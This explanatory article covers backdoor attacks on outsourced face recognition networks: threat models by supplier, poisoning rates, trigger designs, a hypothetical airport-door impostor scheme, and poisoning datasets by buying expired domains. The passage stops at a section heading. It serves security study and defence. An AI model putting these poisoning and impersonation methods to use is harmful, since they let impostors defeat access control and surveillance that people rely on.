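# Backdoor attacks on face recognition systems whose training and hosting are outsourced

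## How does a face recognition system work, and which parts are bought from others?

A face recognition system compares a new photograph of a face with an earlier one and decides whether both show the same person. Phones, border gates, office doors and police databases use these systems. Modern ones run on deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using example images. The organisation that uses the system (the client) often gets the training images, the trained networks or the whole running service from outside suppliers.

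That dependence gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor in the network. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a network with a backdoor might recognise thousands of employees correctly and still accept anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular colleague. It would pass ordinary accuracy tests, because their images don't include anyone wearing those glasses.

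### From the camera to a decision

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, assembled twenty complete recognition systems to attack them. Their design is a good example because they give the size of everything passed between stages. The system rescales the camera image to 640 × 640 pixels and passes it to a face detector. For each face, this network outputs four numbers that define a rectangle around it and ten more that give the positions of five landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.

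The next step is alignment, which uses only geometry and no neural network. Software rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the eyes sit at fixed places, in this design 30% and 70% of the way across the square and a third of the way down. This turns a tilted head upright. The later networks need upright faces, so a detector that outputs wrong landmarks can disrupt every later step.

An antispoofing network then takes a 224 × 224 crop and scores how likely it is to show a live face rather than a photograph, a screen or a mask. If the face passes, the feature extractor converts a 112 × 112 aligned image (about 37,600 colour values) into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the face. The matcher, which is again simple arithmetic, measures how close the new embedding is to a stored one and checks the result against a threshold.

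The system creates the stored embedding at enrolment, when the person first registers. Setting up face unlock on a phone is enrolment, according to *A Tale of Two Errors* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests recognition software. The phone stores a mathematical representation of its owner's face and compares every later face with it.

Commercial services work in much the same way. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells face recognition under the name Rekognition. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* describes four steps: locate the face, crop it and bring it upright, convert it to a "face vector", and compare vectors. These steps don't include antispoofing, so a client who needs it has to add it.

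The system can use this comparison for verification or identification. In verification, it checks whether someone is the owner of a passport, badge or phone, as they claim, by making one comparison against one stored embedding. In identification, nobody has made a claim, so the system searches everyone enrolled and returns a list of likely candidates with their scores. A detective can look through such a list by eye. In automated uses, such as NIST's examples of aircraft boarding and access control, people seldom step in, so the system has to use the threshold to decide whether there is a match.

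### Training the feature extractor

During training, the feature extractor has an extra layer that classifies each image as one of the people in the training set, a task the extractor won't perform in use. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a widely used method, trained on MS1MV2, a set of 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Its extra layer therefore had 85,000 outputs, one per person.

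Each person's output $j$ has a column of 512 weights, $W_j$, which serves as a kind of centre for that person's images. The training code scales both the column and the embedding to a fixed length, so the output depends only on the angle $\theta_j$ between them. A small angle means the image lies near that person's centre.

For a plain classifier it is enough that the right centre is nearer than the wrong ones. That will do for sorting known people, but it can leave one person's embeddings widely scattered and different people's nearly touching, which is a poor basis for comparing strangers. ArcFace makes the task harder by adding a margin $m$ to the angle between an image and its correct centre. For one image whose correct identity is $c$, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, comes to

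$$L_c=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{k\ne c}\exp\bigl(s\,[\cos\theta_k-\cos(\theta_c+m)]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $k$ runs over all the other identities and $s$ is a scaling factor. The training code averages this over a batch of images. Deng and colleagues set $s$ to 64 and $m$ to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

To see what the margin does, suppose there are only two identities, and an image lies 30 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the other. Without the margin, the two scores are 64 × cos 30° = 55.4 and 64 × cos 60° = 32, so the loss is practically zero and training practically stops moving the image. With the margin, the correct score drops to 64 × cos 58.6° = 33.3, barely above 32. The loss is then about 0.24, so training keeps pulling the image towards its centre. Over millions of images, this packs each person's embeddings tightly together and separates them from other people's.

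Two other losses apply the margin differently. CosFace subtracts it from the cosine, and SphereFace multiplies the angle by it. The choice of loss can make little difference to accuracy. With the same training data and network, Deng and colleagues measured 95.15% accuracy for ArcFace and 94.56% for CosFace on AgeDB-30, a test that pairs photographs of people at different ages. Le Roux and colleagues used all three losses across the extractors they attacked.

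After training, engineers discard the classifying layer because its outputs correspond to 85,000 people in a research dataset, who don't include the client's staff or customers. They keep the network up to the embedding, because a network trained to separate so many people also separates people outside the training set. Deng and colleagues tested this by removing anyone who appeared in both the training and the test images.

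### Matching, and its two errors

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The system declares a match when

$$\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}\ \ge\ \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold. Three numbers instead of 512 are enough to see the rule at work. Say the enrolled embedding is (2, 1, 2) and a new photograph gives (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the entries pairwise and adding them up gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both lists have length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. A photograph of someone else gives (1, −2, 2), and the same sum is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, for a cosine of 0.44. At a threshold of 0.6 the system accepts the first photograph and rejects the second. At 0.4 it would accept both.

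Wherever the threshold sits, some decisions will be wrong. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers one and raises the other, so a figure for either means little without its partner. Le Roux and colleagues measured both for five untampered feature extractors on IJB-B, a standard test set:

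| Feature extractor | False non-match rate at 1 false match in 1,000 | False non-match rate at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| ResNet50 | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| RobFaceNet | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 16.7% | 30.7% |

Cutting false matches tenfold roughly doubles the number of genuine users the system rejects. Clients are still under pressure to do so. A draft of NIST's digital identity guidelines tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to the trade news report *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* (Biometric Update).

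Identification needs a stricter threshold than verification, because every enrolled person is another chance for a false match. If the comparisons were independent, a search of 10,000 people at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would return at least one wrong person about 63% of the time. A threshold that suits a phone can therefore be far too loose for an airport. Real search systems are more complicated than a series of separate comparisons, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses separate terms for their error rates, the false positive and false negative identification rates.

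### Closed-set and open-set recognition

A company with 200 employees could, in principle, train a network with 200 outputs, one per employee, and pick the name with the highest score. This is closed-set recognition, in which the system chooses among people fixed at training time. When the company hires a 201st employee, someone has to retrain the network.

Open-set recognition can compare people whom the network never saw in training. To enrol a new employee, the system stores one more embedding and leaves the network unchanged. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to reconstruct faces from stored embeddings, gives enrolment without retraining as a reason why modern systems are open-set by design. It names services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google that keep embeddings as lasting records of identity. These are a few examples and not a market survey, but the practical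 case is strong. An airline would not retrain a network for each new passenger, and a supplier with many clients can sell all of them the same feature extractor.

A backdoor attacker can target a specific person in a closed-set network because that person is one of its outputs. An open-set feature extractor has no output for the victim, who may enrol years after training ends. Most research on backdoors in face recognition has used closed-set classifiers, which Le Roux and colleagues criticize, so its success rates for attacks and defences may not hold for the products that clients buy.

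### Backdoors, triggers and adversarial examples

The pattern, object or facial feature that activates a backdoor is its trigger. For patterns that an attacker adds to an image digitally, Le Roux and colleagues write the operation as a formula. If $x$ is the clean image and $T$ the trigger pattern, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-M)\otimes x+\alpha\,M\otimes T+(1-\alpha)\,M\otimes x$$

The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones that marks where the trigger goes, and $\otimes$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Pixels where the mask is 0 stay the same, and pixels where it is 1 become a blend of the original and the pattern, with $\alpha$ setting the pattern's share. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.3, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 200 ends up at 130.

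One trigger in that study is a patch of random coloured dots, 15 pixels on a side, that fully replaces the bottom right corner of the aligned face ($\alpha$ = 1) and covers under 2% of the image. Another is a faint sine wave, a pattern of regular stripes, spread over the whole face at $\alpha$ = 0.3. The formula does not cover physical triggers such as glasses or a sticky note, which have to reach the network through a camera. It also does not cover some attacks in which the trigger is the impostor's own face.

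A common way to plant a backdoor in a network is to alter some of its training images. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. At a rate of 5%, which Le Roux and colleagues used in some of their attacks on feature extractors, an attacker would have to alter about 290,000 of the images in MS1MV2. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works as the attacker intended. For an antispoofing network, the input is a photograph or screen that carries the trigger, and the attack succeeds if the network classifies it as live. For a feature extractor, the usual input is a pair of different people who both wear the trigger, and the attack succeeds if they match. The attack success rate is then the false match rate for pairs wearing the trigger. It needs to be compared with the ordinary false match rate, because even a 3%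 success rate is a thirtyfold increase at a threshold that otherwise lets through 1 pair in 1,000.

A backdoor is put in by tampering with a network or its training, whereas an adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a weakness already present in an untampered network. Le Roux and colleagues included one adversarial attack for comparison, a printed face covering whose pattern other researchers had optimised against honest feature extractors. Anyone who wears it gets nearly the same embedding, so an accomplice can enrol while wearing it and an impostor who wears it later will match the accomplice. Some backdoors allow the same fraud, and some backdoor attackers also compute their triggers by optimisation. A client can remove a backdoor by replacing the network with a clean copy, but the clean copy will still have the weakness that an adversarial example exploits.

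### What clients get from others

Hardly anyone makes their training data alone. Deng and colleagues trained their network on MS1MV2 with four graphics processors, for the equivalent of about sixteen passes through the dataset. A medium-sized company could afford that, but it would have far more trouble finding millions of correctly labelled photographs of 85,000 people. MS1MV2 is itself a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, an earlier collection of celebrity photographs from the web. Deng and colleagues hired annotators familiar with particular ethnic groups to settle the difficult cases. Le Roux and colleagues got MS1MV2 through a software library that offers it together with seven test sets, so several groups had already handled the images. The two other networks in Le Roux and colleagues' pipeline needed their own datasets, one for detection and one for antispoofing.

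A client may also pay someone else to run the training, rent machines for it from a cloud provider, or skip training and use a finished network. Deng and colleagues released their trained networks along with their data and code. The larger of the two networks in the paper takes up 250 megabytes without its classifying layer and processes a face in about 15 milliseconds. Commercial developers also sell finished algorithms, and buyers can compare the error rates of those entered in NIST's continuing public test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists Iris ID, FPT Telecom of Vietnam, id3 and ROC among the entrants in one round. Error rates on ordinary faces are weak evidence about tampering, because nearly all the feature extractors that Le Roux and colleagues backdoored did about as well on IJB-B as the clean ones.

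With a hosted service such as Amazon's Rekognition, the network stays on the provider's machines and the client never receives it. The client enrols people by adding their faces to a collection, which holds face vectors instead of photographs. Each face gets an ID that later searches can use, as AWS's *SearchFaces* describes. To identify someone, the client sends an image, and AWS returns the matching faces in order of similarity. To verify someone, the client can send two images to compare. AWS's *CompareFaces* warns that the method is probabilistic and advises having a person review any result that affects someone's rights, privacy or access to services. AWS's *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence* describes the similarity score as "a statistical measure" of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person. This score need not be the cosine itself.

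## What could each supplier do, and what could the client check?

A company that sells training images can tamper with little besides those images, while a company that hosts the whole service can tamper with almost everything, and the client sees only the service's output. Security researchers set out such differences in a threat model, a description of what an attacker controls, knows and wants. *A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses* (Le Roux, Bourbao and colleagues, 2024) revised the threat model for face recognition because outsourced training and hosting had become common. It defines a backdoor attack as tampering with either the training or the deployment of a network, so a network can be clean on delivery and acquire its backdoor later, on the host's machines.

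The survey reviews the attacks and defences demonstrated on face networks up to then. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, whose team included three of the survey's four authors, cite it for two gaps in that work: it focused on closed-set classifiers, and it tended to test one network by itself, usually the one used for matching. They ran their own experiments on complete pipelines to fill both gaps. They also found few studies of backdoors in antispoofing networks and none of backdoors in face detectors.

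| Attacker | Controls | Needs to know | Client can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Images, and often labels | Almost nothing about the network | The images and labels, the training and the weights |
| Outside trainer | Images, labels, loss function and weights | What accuracy the client expects | The delivered weights, and any data the client supplied |
| Publisher of pretrained weights | The same as an outside trainer | Nothing about the particular client | The weights, and sometimes a description of the training data |
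| Host | The network, the stored embeddings and every answer | Nothing it doesn't already have | Only the answers |
| Insider at a supplier | Whatever the job gives access to | How colleagues check the work | The same as for the insider's employer |

### From training images to the running service

A data provider has the least control of any supplier but can still plant a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues put all-to-one backdoors into feature extractors by altering only training images and their labels. Their method does not require changing the loss function or knowing which network the client will train. On one extractor, a poisoning rate of 0.05% gave an attack success rate above 99%, but a rate of 0.01% failed to implant the backdoor. In a dataset the size of MS1MV2, those rates are about 2,900 and 580 images.

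Some attackers could succeed with less knowledge or access. *Wicked Oddities*, a 2025 conference paper, considers an attacker who supplies images of a single class, such as one person's photographs for a face recognition system, and knows neither the network nor any other class in the training set. This attacker can still make clean-label attacks more successful by carefully choosing which few images to poison. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), an attacker who is not a supplier gets poisoned photographs into the system through the form that new users fill in to register their faces. This works only on systems that retrain when someone registers, which excludes open-set systems.

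The client of a data provider is in the best position to check, because it holds every image and does its own training. But a reviewer looking at one image a second, eight hours a day, would need about 200 working days to get through MS1MV2 once, and might still miss a clean-label image or a faint pattern. Clients also tend to check less carefully than they should. In the scenario of *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022), the person assembling the dataset trusts the party that supplies the poisoned images.

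An outside trainer can poison images too, and can also change the loss function so that training rewards the backdoor directly. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, attacked open-set recognition by controlling both the data and the loss. The client can keep back some test images that the trainer never sees. *FaceHack* (2020) builds its threat model around this precaution, but it fails, as any accuracy test does on images without the trigger. The trainer mainly has to avoid poisoning so many images that ordinary accuracy drops. Repeating the training and comparing the results would be a stronger check, but clients often outsource training because they lack the computing power to do it themselves.

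A publisher of pretrained weights has the same control over the network as an outside trainer. Anyone can download trained networks for free from websites called "model zoos". *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) includes downloaded networks among the ways a client can end up with a backdoor, even if the client trains the network further on its own data. The publisher doesn't know who will use the network, so it can't easily target a particular victim. An all-to-one backdoor suits this attacker better, because it can go unused until an accomplice enrols somewhere. The publisher could also edit the weights directly, without poisoning the training. The client does have the weights, though, and can test them for as long as it likes.

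A client of a hosted service can check even less. Unnervik (2024) argues in *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* that face recognition is moving towards such services because it needs more data, computing power and expertise, and that clients lose oversight as a result. In *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, Kallas (2025) told a Paris workshop that many defences need more than a service's answers. They use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input or weights, or they read the network's internal values. An interface that returns only answers provides neither. The host can also replace the network after the client has tested it.

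A dishonest host has little need for a backdoor, because it could add an impostor's embedding to the client's collection or return a false match. A backdoor is more useful to someone who can tamper with the host's network only once and has no access to its live answers, such as the supplier of the host's training data. Hosts buy data and download weights, so a client can inherit a backdoor from a company it has never dealt with.

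The attack could also come from a single employee. Unnervik and colleagues list infiltration of the team that collects the data or trains the network as a route, along with bought data, rented computing and downloaded weights. An insider has the same control as the employer but must hide the work from colleagues as well as the client. This is the only route that stays open if the client does everything itself.

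### What the attacker wants

A one-to-one backdoor lets one particular impostor pass as one particular victim. Unnervik and colleagues illustrate it with photographs of two actors, with Bruce Lee as the impostor, Rowan Atkinson as the victim, and a checkerboard pattern as the trigger. The system measures the distance between face embeddings, where a smaller distance means more similar faces, and accepts any pair closer than 0.25. Adding the trigger reduces Lee's distance from Atkinson from 1.32 to 0.19, so the system accepts him as Atkinson instead of rejecting him. The attacker has to choose both the impostor and the victim before training and include both in the training data, so the method is little use against a victim whose identity the attacker learns only later.

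An all-to-one backdoor works for anybody who wears the trigger. A closed-set network with this backdoor identifies every wearer as the same existing person, such as the company director. A backdoored feature extractor instead gives all faces with the trigger nearly the same embedding, in a region of the embedding space reserved during poisoned training. At first that embedding matches nobody the client has enrolled, so the attacker needs an accomplice.

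A master face attack needs no accomplice, because the attacker matches people who enrolled normally. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) demonstrated it on a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The trigger was the attacker's own face. The attacker need not know the victims in advance, so the attack can also target users who enrol after it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that it succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. The attacker in that experiment designed the network, prepared the data and ran the training.

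This backdoor would be the most useful to an attacker, but it seems to be the hardest to build into the feature extractors now in common use. Using poisoned data alone, Le Roux and colleagues reached at most 15.2% on extractors trained with margin losses such as ArcFace. That is far above an ordinary false match rate, but their highest rates came from the networks that were also worst at ordinary recognition.

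Other attackers want the system not to recognise them. Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva (2023), in *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems*, a briefing for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, treat concealment as a separate aim from impersonation. Someone might want to avoid surveillance or make a later investigation harder. Le Roux and colleagues do not study concealment, but an impersonation backdoor can provide it as a side effect. In the example with the two actors, Lee wearing the checkerboard is at a distance of 0.87 from his own ordinary photograph, well outside the limit of 0.25, so a watchlist search for Lee would miss him.

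Maple and colleagues list sunglasses, make-up and fake beards among the ways to avoid recognition. These are easier than a backdoor because none of them requires tampering with a supplier. A backdoor would be worth the extra effort mainly where staff would challenge an obvious disguise.

### How the two-step attack works

In a hypothetical attack, an airport uses a backdoored feature extractor to control a staff door. The trigger is a beige sticky note held in front of the face, one of the objects Le Roux and colleagues tested. A baggage handler working with the attacker holds up the note while enrolling. The extractor outputs the reserved embedding, and the system stores it under the handler's name.

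Later a stranger comes to the door with a similar note. The extractor again outputs an embedding close to the reserved one, the comparison clears the threshold, and the door opens. The log records that the handler came in. Other strangers can do the same while the handler's account stays active, and none of them has to look like the handler or appear in the training data.

The stranger gets only the handler's access rights, so the attacker has to recruit a handler who has the access the attacker wants. In effect, the backdoor lets people share access as they could by lending badges, which face recognition was supposed to prevent. The stored embedding represents the trigger more than the handler's face, so the handler may also have to bring the note to work every day, unless the system accepts more than one enrolled image per person.

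Supervised enrolment is a serious obstacle to this version of the attack, because an officer taking photographs at a counter would tell the handler to put the note away. An attacker who expects supervision needs either a trigger that the officer has no reason to question or a complicit officer. *FaceHack* used facial characteristics as triggers, which are much harder to forbid than an object. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that backdoors may allow smaller and less conspicuous triggers than the printed face covering that works against untampered networks. If they are right, attackers have a good reason to plant a backdoor.

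Much enrolment happens without an officer. People enrol on their phones at home, and a hosted service can enrol people from image files the client sends. Whoever prepares those files could digitally add a pattern that was never in front of the camera. Automatic quality checks are a poor substitute for a person. When Le Roux and colleagues added a network that scores the quality of face images, it passed 90% of the faces carrying their small patch of coloured dots and 70% of those covered with faint stripes.

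Enrolment and the break-in usually happen on different days, which also makes the attack harder. In the physical test with sticky notes, about 70% of attempts succeeded when both photographs were taken on the same day, and about 20% when they were taken on different days. The lower rate could still be enough for a patient attacker if the door allows repeated attempts.

The client can require faces to be uncovered at enrolment, however little it knows about its suppliers. If someone who doesn't gain from breaking this rule enforces it, it works against visible backdoor triggers and the printed face covering. It does nothing against a one-to-one or master face attack, where the victims enrol honestly.

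### Buying a way into the training data

All of this assumes that an attacker can get altered images into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with very little money and without working at a supplier. Some datasets are distributed as lists of labelled web links, partly for copyright and privacy reasons, and each user downloads the images from those links. If the registration of a linked domain lapses, whoever buys the domain next can change the image that the link returns, while its label in the list stays the same.

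The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all the lookups failed. They then checked which of the expired domains were for sale and worked out how many images an attacker could control for $1,000, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar. Three of the datasets consist of faces:

| Face dataset | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
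|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

People were still downloading these old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year, returning an error message instead of an image. To separate real downloads from stray web traffic, they counted only visitors who requested at least 90% of the links they controlled in a dataset, including some on each of the six domains. By this strict measure, VGG Face had at least three downloads a month and FaceScrub at least seven.

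The buyer of a domain can't edit labels but can get much the same result. If a link is labelled as showing a certain actor, the buyer can return a photograph of someone else wearing the trigger, which puts a mislabelled, poisoned image in the client's dataset. Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of substitution on their own copy of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. Replacing 1,000 images while leaving the captions unchanged was enough to make the trained network misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The network was trained to match pictures with text, not to recognise faces.

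Buying expired domains may be enough to plant a face backdoor, but the evidence is inconclusive. An attacker could buy control of 0.17% of VGG Face for $1,000, more than three times the 0.05% that worked for Le Roux and colleagues. However, all the poisoned images in that experiment carried one person's label, while links on expired domains are likely to be scattered over many people. Le Roux and colleagues also trained extractors on triggered faces with randomly shuffled labels, which is closer to what a domain buyer could arrange. Those networks matched pairs of different people wearing the trigger at least 95% of the time, so they would work for the two-step attack, but the poisoning rate was 5%, about thirty times what $1,000 would buy.

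A client can block this route with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. The publisher of the list includes a hash for each image, and the client discards any download that doesn't match. VGG Face came without hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig have them, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the third-party download tools didn't check them. A client that checks hashes will also discard images that a website has harmlessly resized. Hashes only show that the client received what the publisher collected, so they don't protect against a dishonest publisher.

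A client who downloads a finished archive of images, as Le Roux and colleagues did with MS1MV2, avoids the problem of expired domains but has to trust everyone who handled the archive.

### Has anyone found one in use?

As of 2024 there was no confirmed case of such an attack on a real system. Unnervik and colleagues wrote that the weakness of detection methods "only allows us to speculate" about whether anyone had carried one out. They were writing about machine learning in general, and face recognition is harder to check than most machine learning systems because few detection methods work on open-set networks.

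Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already used their attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, one domain met these criteria, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, but so many millions of its images had changed that they could inspect only a sample of the domains by hand. They did not search the three face datasets, where a larger share of the links had expired.

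A client who caught an impostor at the door would probably blame an ordinary false match, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A better clue to an all-to-one backdoor would be several different people accepted under the same enrolled name, all with the same object or marking on their faces. To notice this, the client would have to keep the camera images and have someone compare them, because a log of names and times would not show the faces.

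## How does poisoned training data create a backdoor in a face classifier?

Suppose a company trains a closed-set network to recognize its 200 employees, using 100 photographs of each from a supplier. The supplier secretly adds 100 photographs of 100 different employees, none of them the director, each with the same green sticker on the forehead, and labels them all with the director's name. The poisoning rate is 100 in 20,100, or about 0.5%.

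The faces in these images don't help the network predict the label, because an accountant who appears once as the director also appears 100 times under her own name. But the sticker always appears with the director's name. If the network learns that the sticker means the director, it can match the labels of all the poisoned images with one rule instead of memorising 100 separate exceptions.

The loss shows how strongly training favours that rule. A plain classifier gives each person $k$ a score $z_k$, and its loss on an image with label $y$ is

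$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A network that has learned the clean images well but not yet the sticker might score the person in the picture 10 higher than each of the other 199. The loss on a clean image is then about 0.009, which adds up to 180 over 20,000 images. On a poisoned image, the network still gives the wearer's real name the highest score, so the loss is about 10, which adds up to 1,000 over 100 images. The poisoned 0.5% of the dataset therefore accounts for 85% of the total loss. Training keeps changing the weights until the sticker adds more than 10 to the director's score. Clean photographs have no sticker, so their scores change little and accuracy barely changes.

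### Digits and road signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) warned in *BadNets* that this effect makes it risky to outsource training. They used the term "model supply chain", by analogy with physical goods, for the route by which trained networks reach clients. In their scenario, the client chooses the network's design, so the trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger. The poisoned data has to train a single network to both classify ordinary inputs and detect the trigger.

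The experiments started with handwritten digits and a trigger of one bright pixel in the corner, and tested all 90 ways of making the classifier mistake one digit for another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. Some first-layer filters, small grids of weights that each respond to a local pattern, appeared to respond only to the trigger.

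The next networks classified American road signs, and the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note. For each of three sticker designs, the backdoored network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. The team also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

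Gu and colleagues then simulated a client who downloads the American network and retrains its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When the attacker multiplied the weights into the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20 before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. After retraining, the trigger still caused mistakes, but not a particular wrong answer. In a face classifier, that would help someone who wants to avoid recognition more than someone who wants to pass as the director.

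### Blended patterns and glasses

Also in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face networks in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training data and can only add a few images. The dataset had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, and each pass of training drew 90 frames per person, or 115,470 frames. Without poisoning, a network called DeepID identified the person correctly in 97.83% of test images. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 0.85.

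The team's smallest attack needed five training images, all copies of one photograph with slight random noise added and labelled as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the network assigned the false identity to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Because every test image came from the same photograph, the result does not show that the attack would work at a door, where a camera would take a new photograph of the impostor.

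Other triggers worked on any face. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern into the whole photograph, keeping it faint in training images because a reviewer might notice it, and making it stronger in use. With random noise blended at 20% strength into 115 training images and at 50% in use, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time. They also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the images drawn in each training pass, gave a success rate of about 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, and different glasses never set off the backdoor.

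The figure of about 50 images holds only for some triggers. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in training and solid in use, 57 images were still enough for the purple sunglasses, but attacks with large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. They suggest the frames are harder to learn because they cover less of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

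To test real glasses, the team photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs, sunglasses and reading glasses. For each person tested, they trained the network on the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited faces. In sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on all five photographs of two people, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. In reading glasses, 80 poisoned images were enough for it to work on at least one of each person's five photographs. Success rates based on five photographs are rough, but they were enough to show that shop-bought glasses could work on a face absent from the training data. Edited images alone did not work, so the attacker needed real photographs among the poisoned images.

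Chen and colleagues tried three defences. They first counted the images per person to see whether the target had suspiciously many, but this didn't help because the counts already varied widely in the clean dataset. Discarding the 5% of images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. In the third defence, the client started from VGG-Face, a published face network. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers, which they treated as clean, and trained only a new final layer on the poisoned data.

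| Trigger | Poisoned images and success rate, DeepID trained from scratch | Poisoned images and success rate, VGG-Face with clean early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one photograph | 5 images, 100% | 5 images, 100% |
| Random noise, blended in | 115 images, 97.4% | 11 images, 99.9% |
| Cartoon cat, blended in | 230 images, 95.7% | 1,154 images, 92.7% |
| Purple sunglasses, solid in training | 57 images, about 90% | 230 images, 93.1% |
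| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 images, over 90% | 1,154 images, 95.1% |

The clean layers made it harder to plant a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, but easier to plant one triggered by random noise. A client can't know which trigger an attacker will choose, so clean layers aren't much of a defence.

### Planting a backdoor without the training images

Someone who downloads a trained network usually doesn't get the photographs it was trained on. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to poison such a network without those photographs, by computing the poisoned data from the network itself. Its face experiments also used VGG-Face.

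The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a small logo in one corner, and picks a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. A search then adjusts the pixels inside that shape to make the neuron's output as high as possible. In one case the output rose from 0 to 107. Because the network already reacts strongly to this trigger, retraining only has to link the reaction to the target's name.

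To keep the network accurate on ordinary faces, the attacker also needs substitutes for the missing photographs. A similar search starts from an average face and adjusts its pixels until the network assigns a high confidence score to a certain person, and the attacker repeats this for everyone on the list. Most of the resulting images look nothing like the people. The attacker then retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on two versions of each synthetic face, one labeled with its own name and one with the trigger added and labeled with the target's name. On a laptop, generating the synthetic faces took about three and a half days and everything else took less than four hours.

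With a logo covering 7% of the image, the network gave the target's name to 95.5% of triggered photographs of people on its list and 100% of triggered photographs of outsiders. Accuracy on photographs without the trigger fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. Outsiders are easier to misidentify because the network has no correct name for them. The difference grew when Liu and colleagues made a square trigger 70% transparent. The trigger then worked on 36% of photographs of listed people and 91% of photographs of outsiders. An impostor will often be an outsider, so the figures for outsiders are more relevant.

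The synthetic faces were necessary. When the team retrained the network without them, using public photographs stamped with the trigger, the attack worked on 99% of those photographs but on only 36% of triggered photographs of listed people.

Liu and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, a defence that coarsens an image to try to destroy delicate patterns. Reducing the colours made the attack more successful. With one bit per colour channel, its success rate on listed people rose from 84% to 97%, while clean accuracy fell from 72% to 30%. Blurring worked better, but the attacker had prepared for it by including blurred images in the retraining. The strongest blur reduced the attack's success rate on listed people from 86% to 52% and lowered clean accuracy by nine points, but the success rate on outsiders was still 98%.

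A simple count of errors looked more useful. The clean network's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the people on its list, while the backdoored network's were concentrated on the target. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they counted mistakes on triggered images. If they did, a client who doesn't have the trigger couldn't repeat the check.

### Why correct labels make the attack harder

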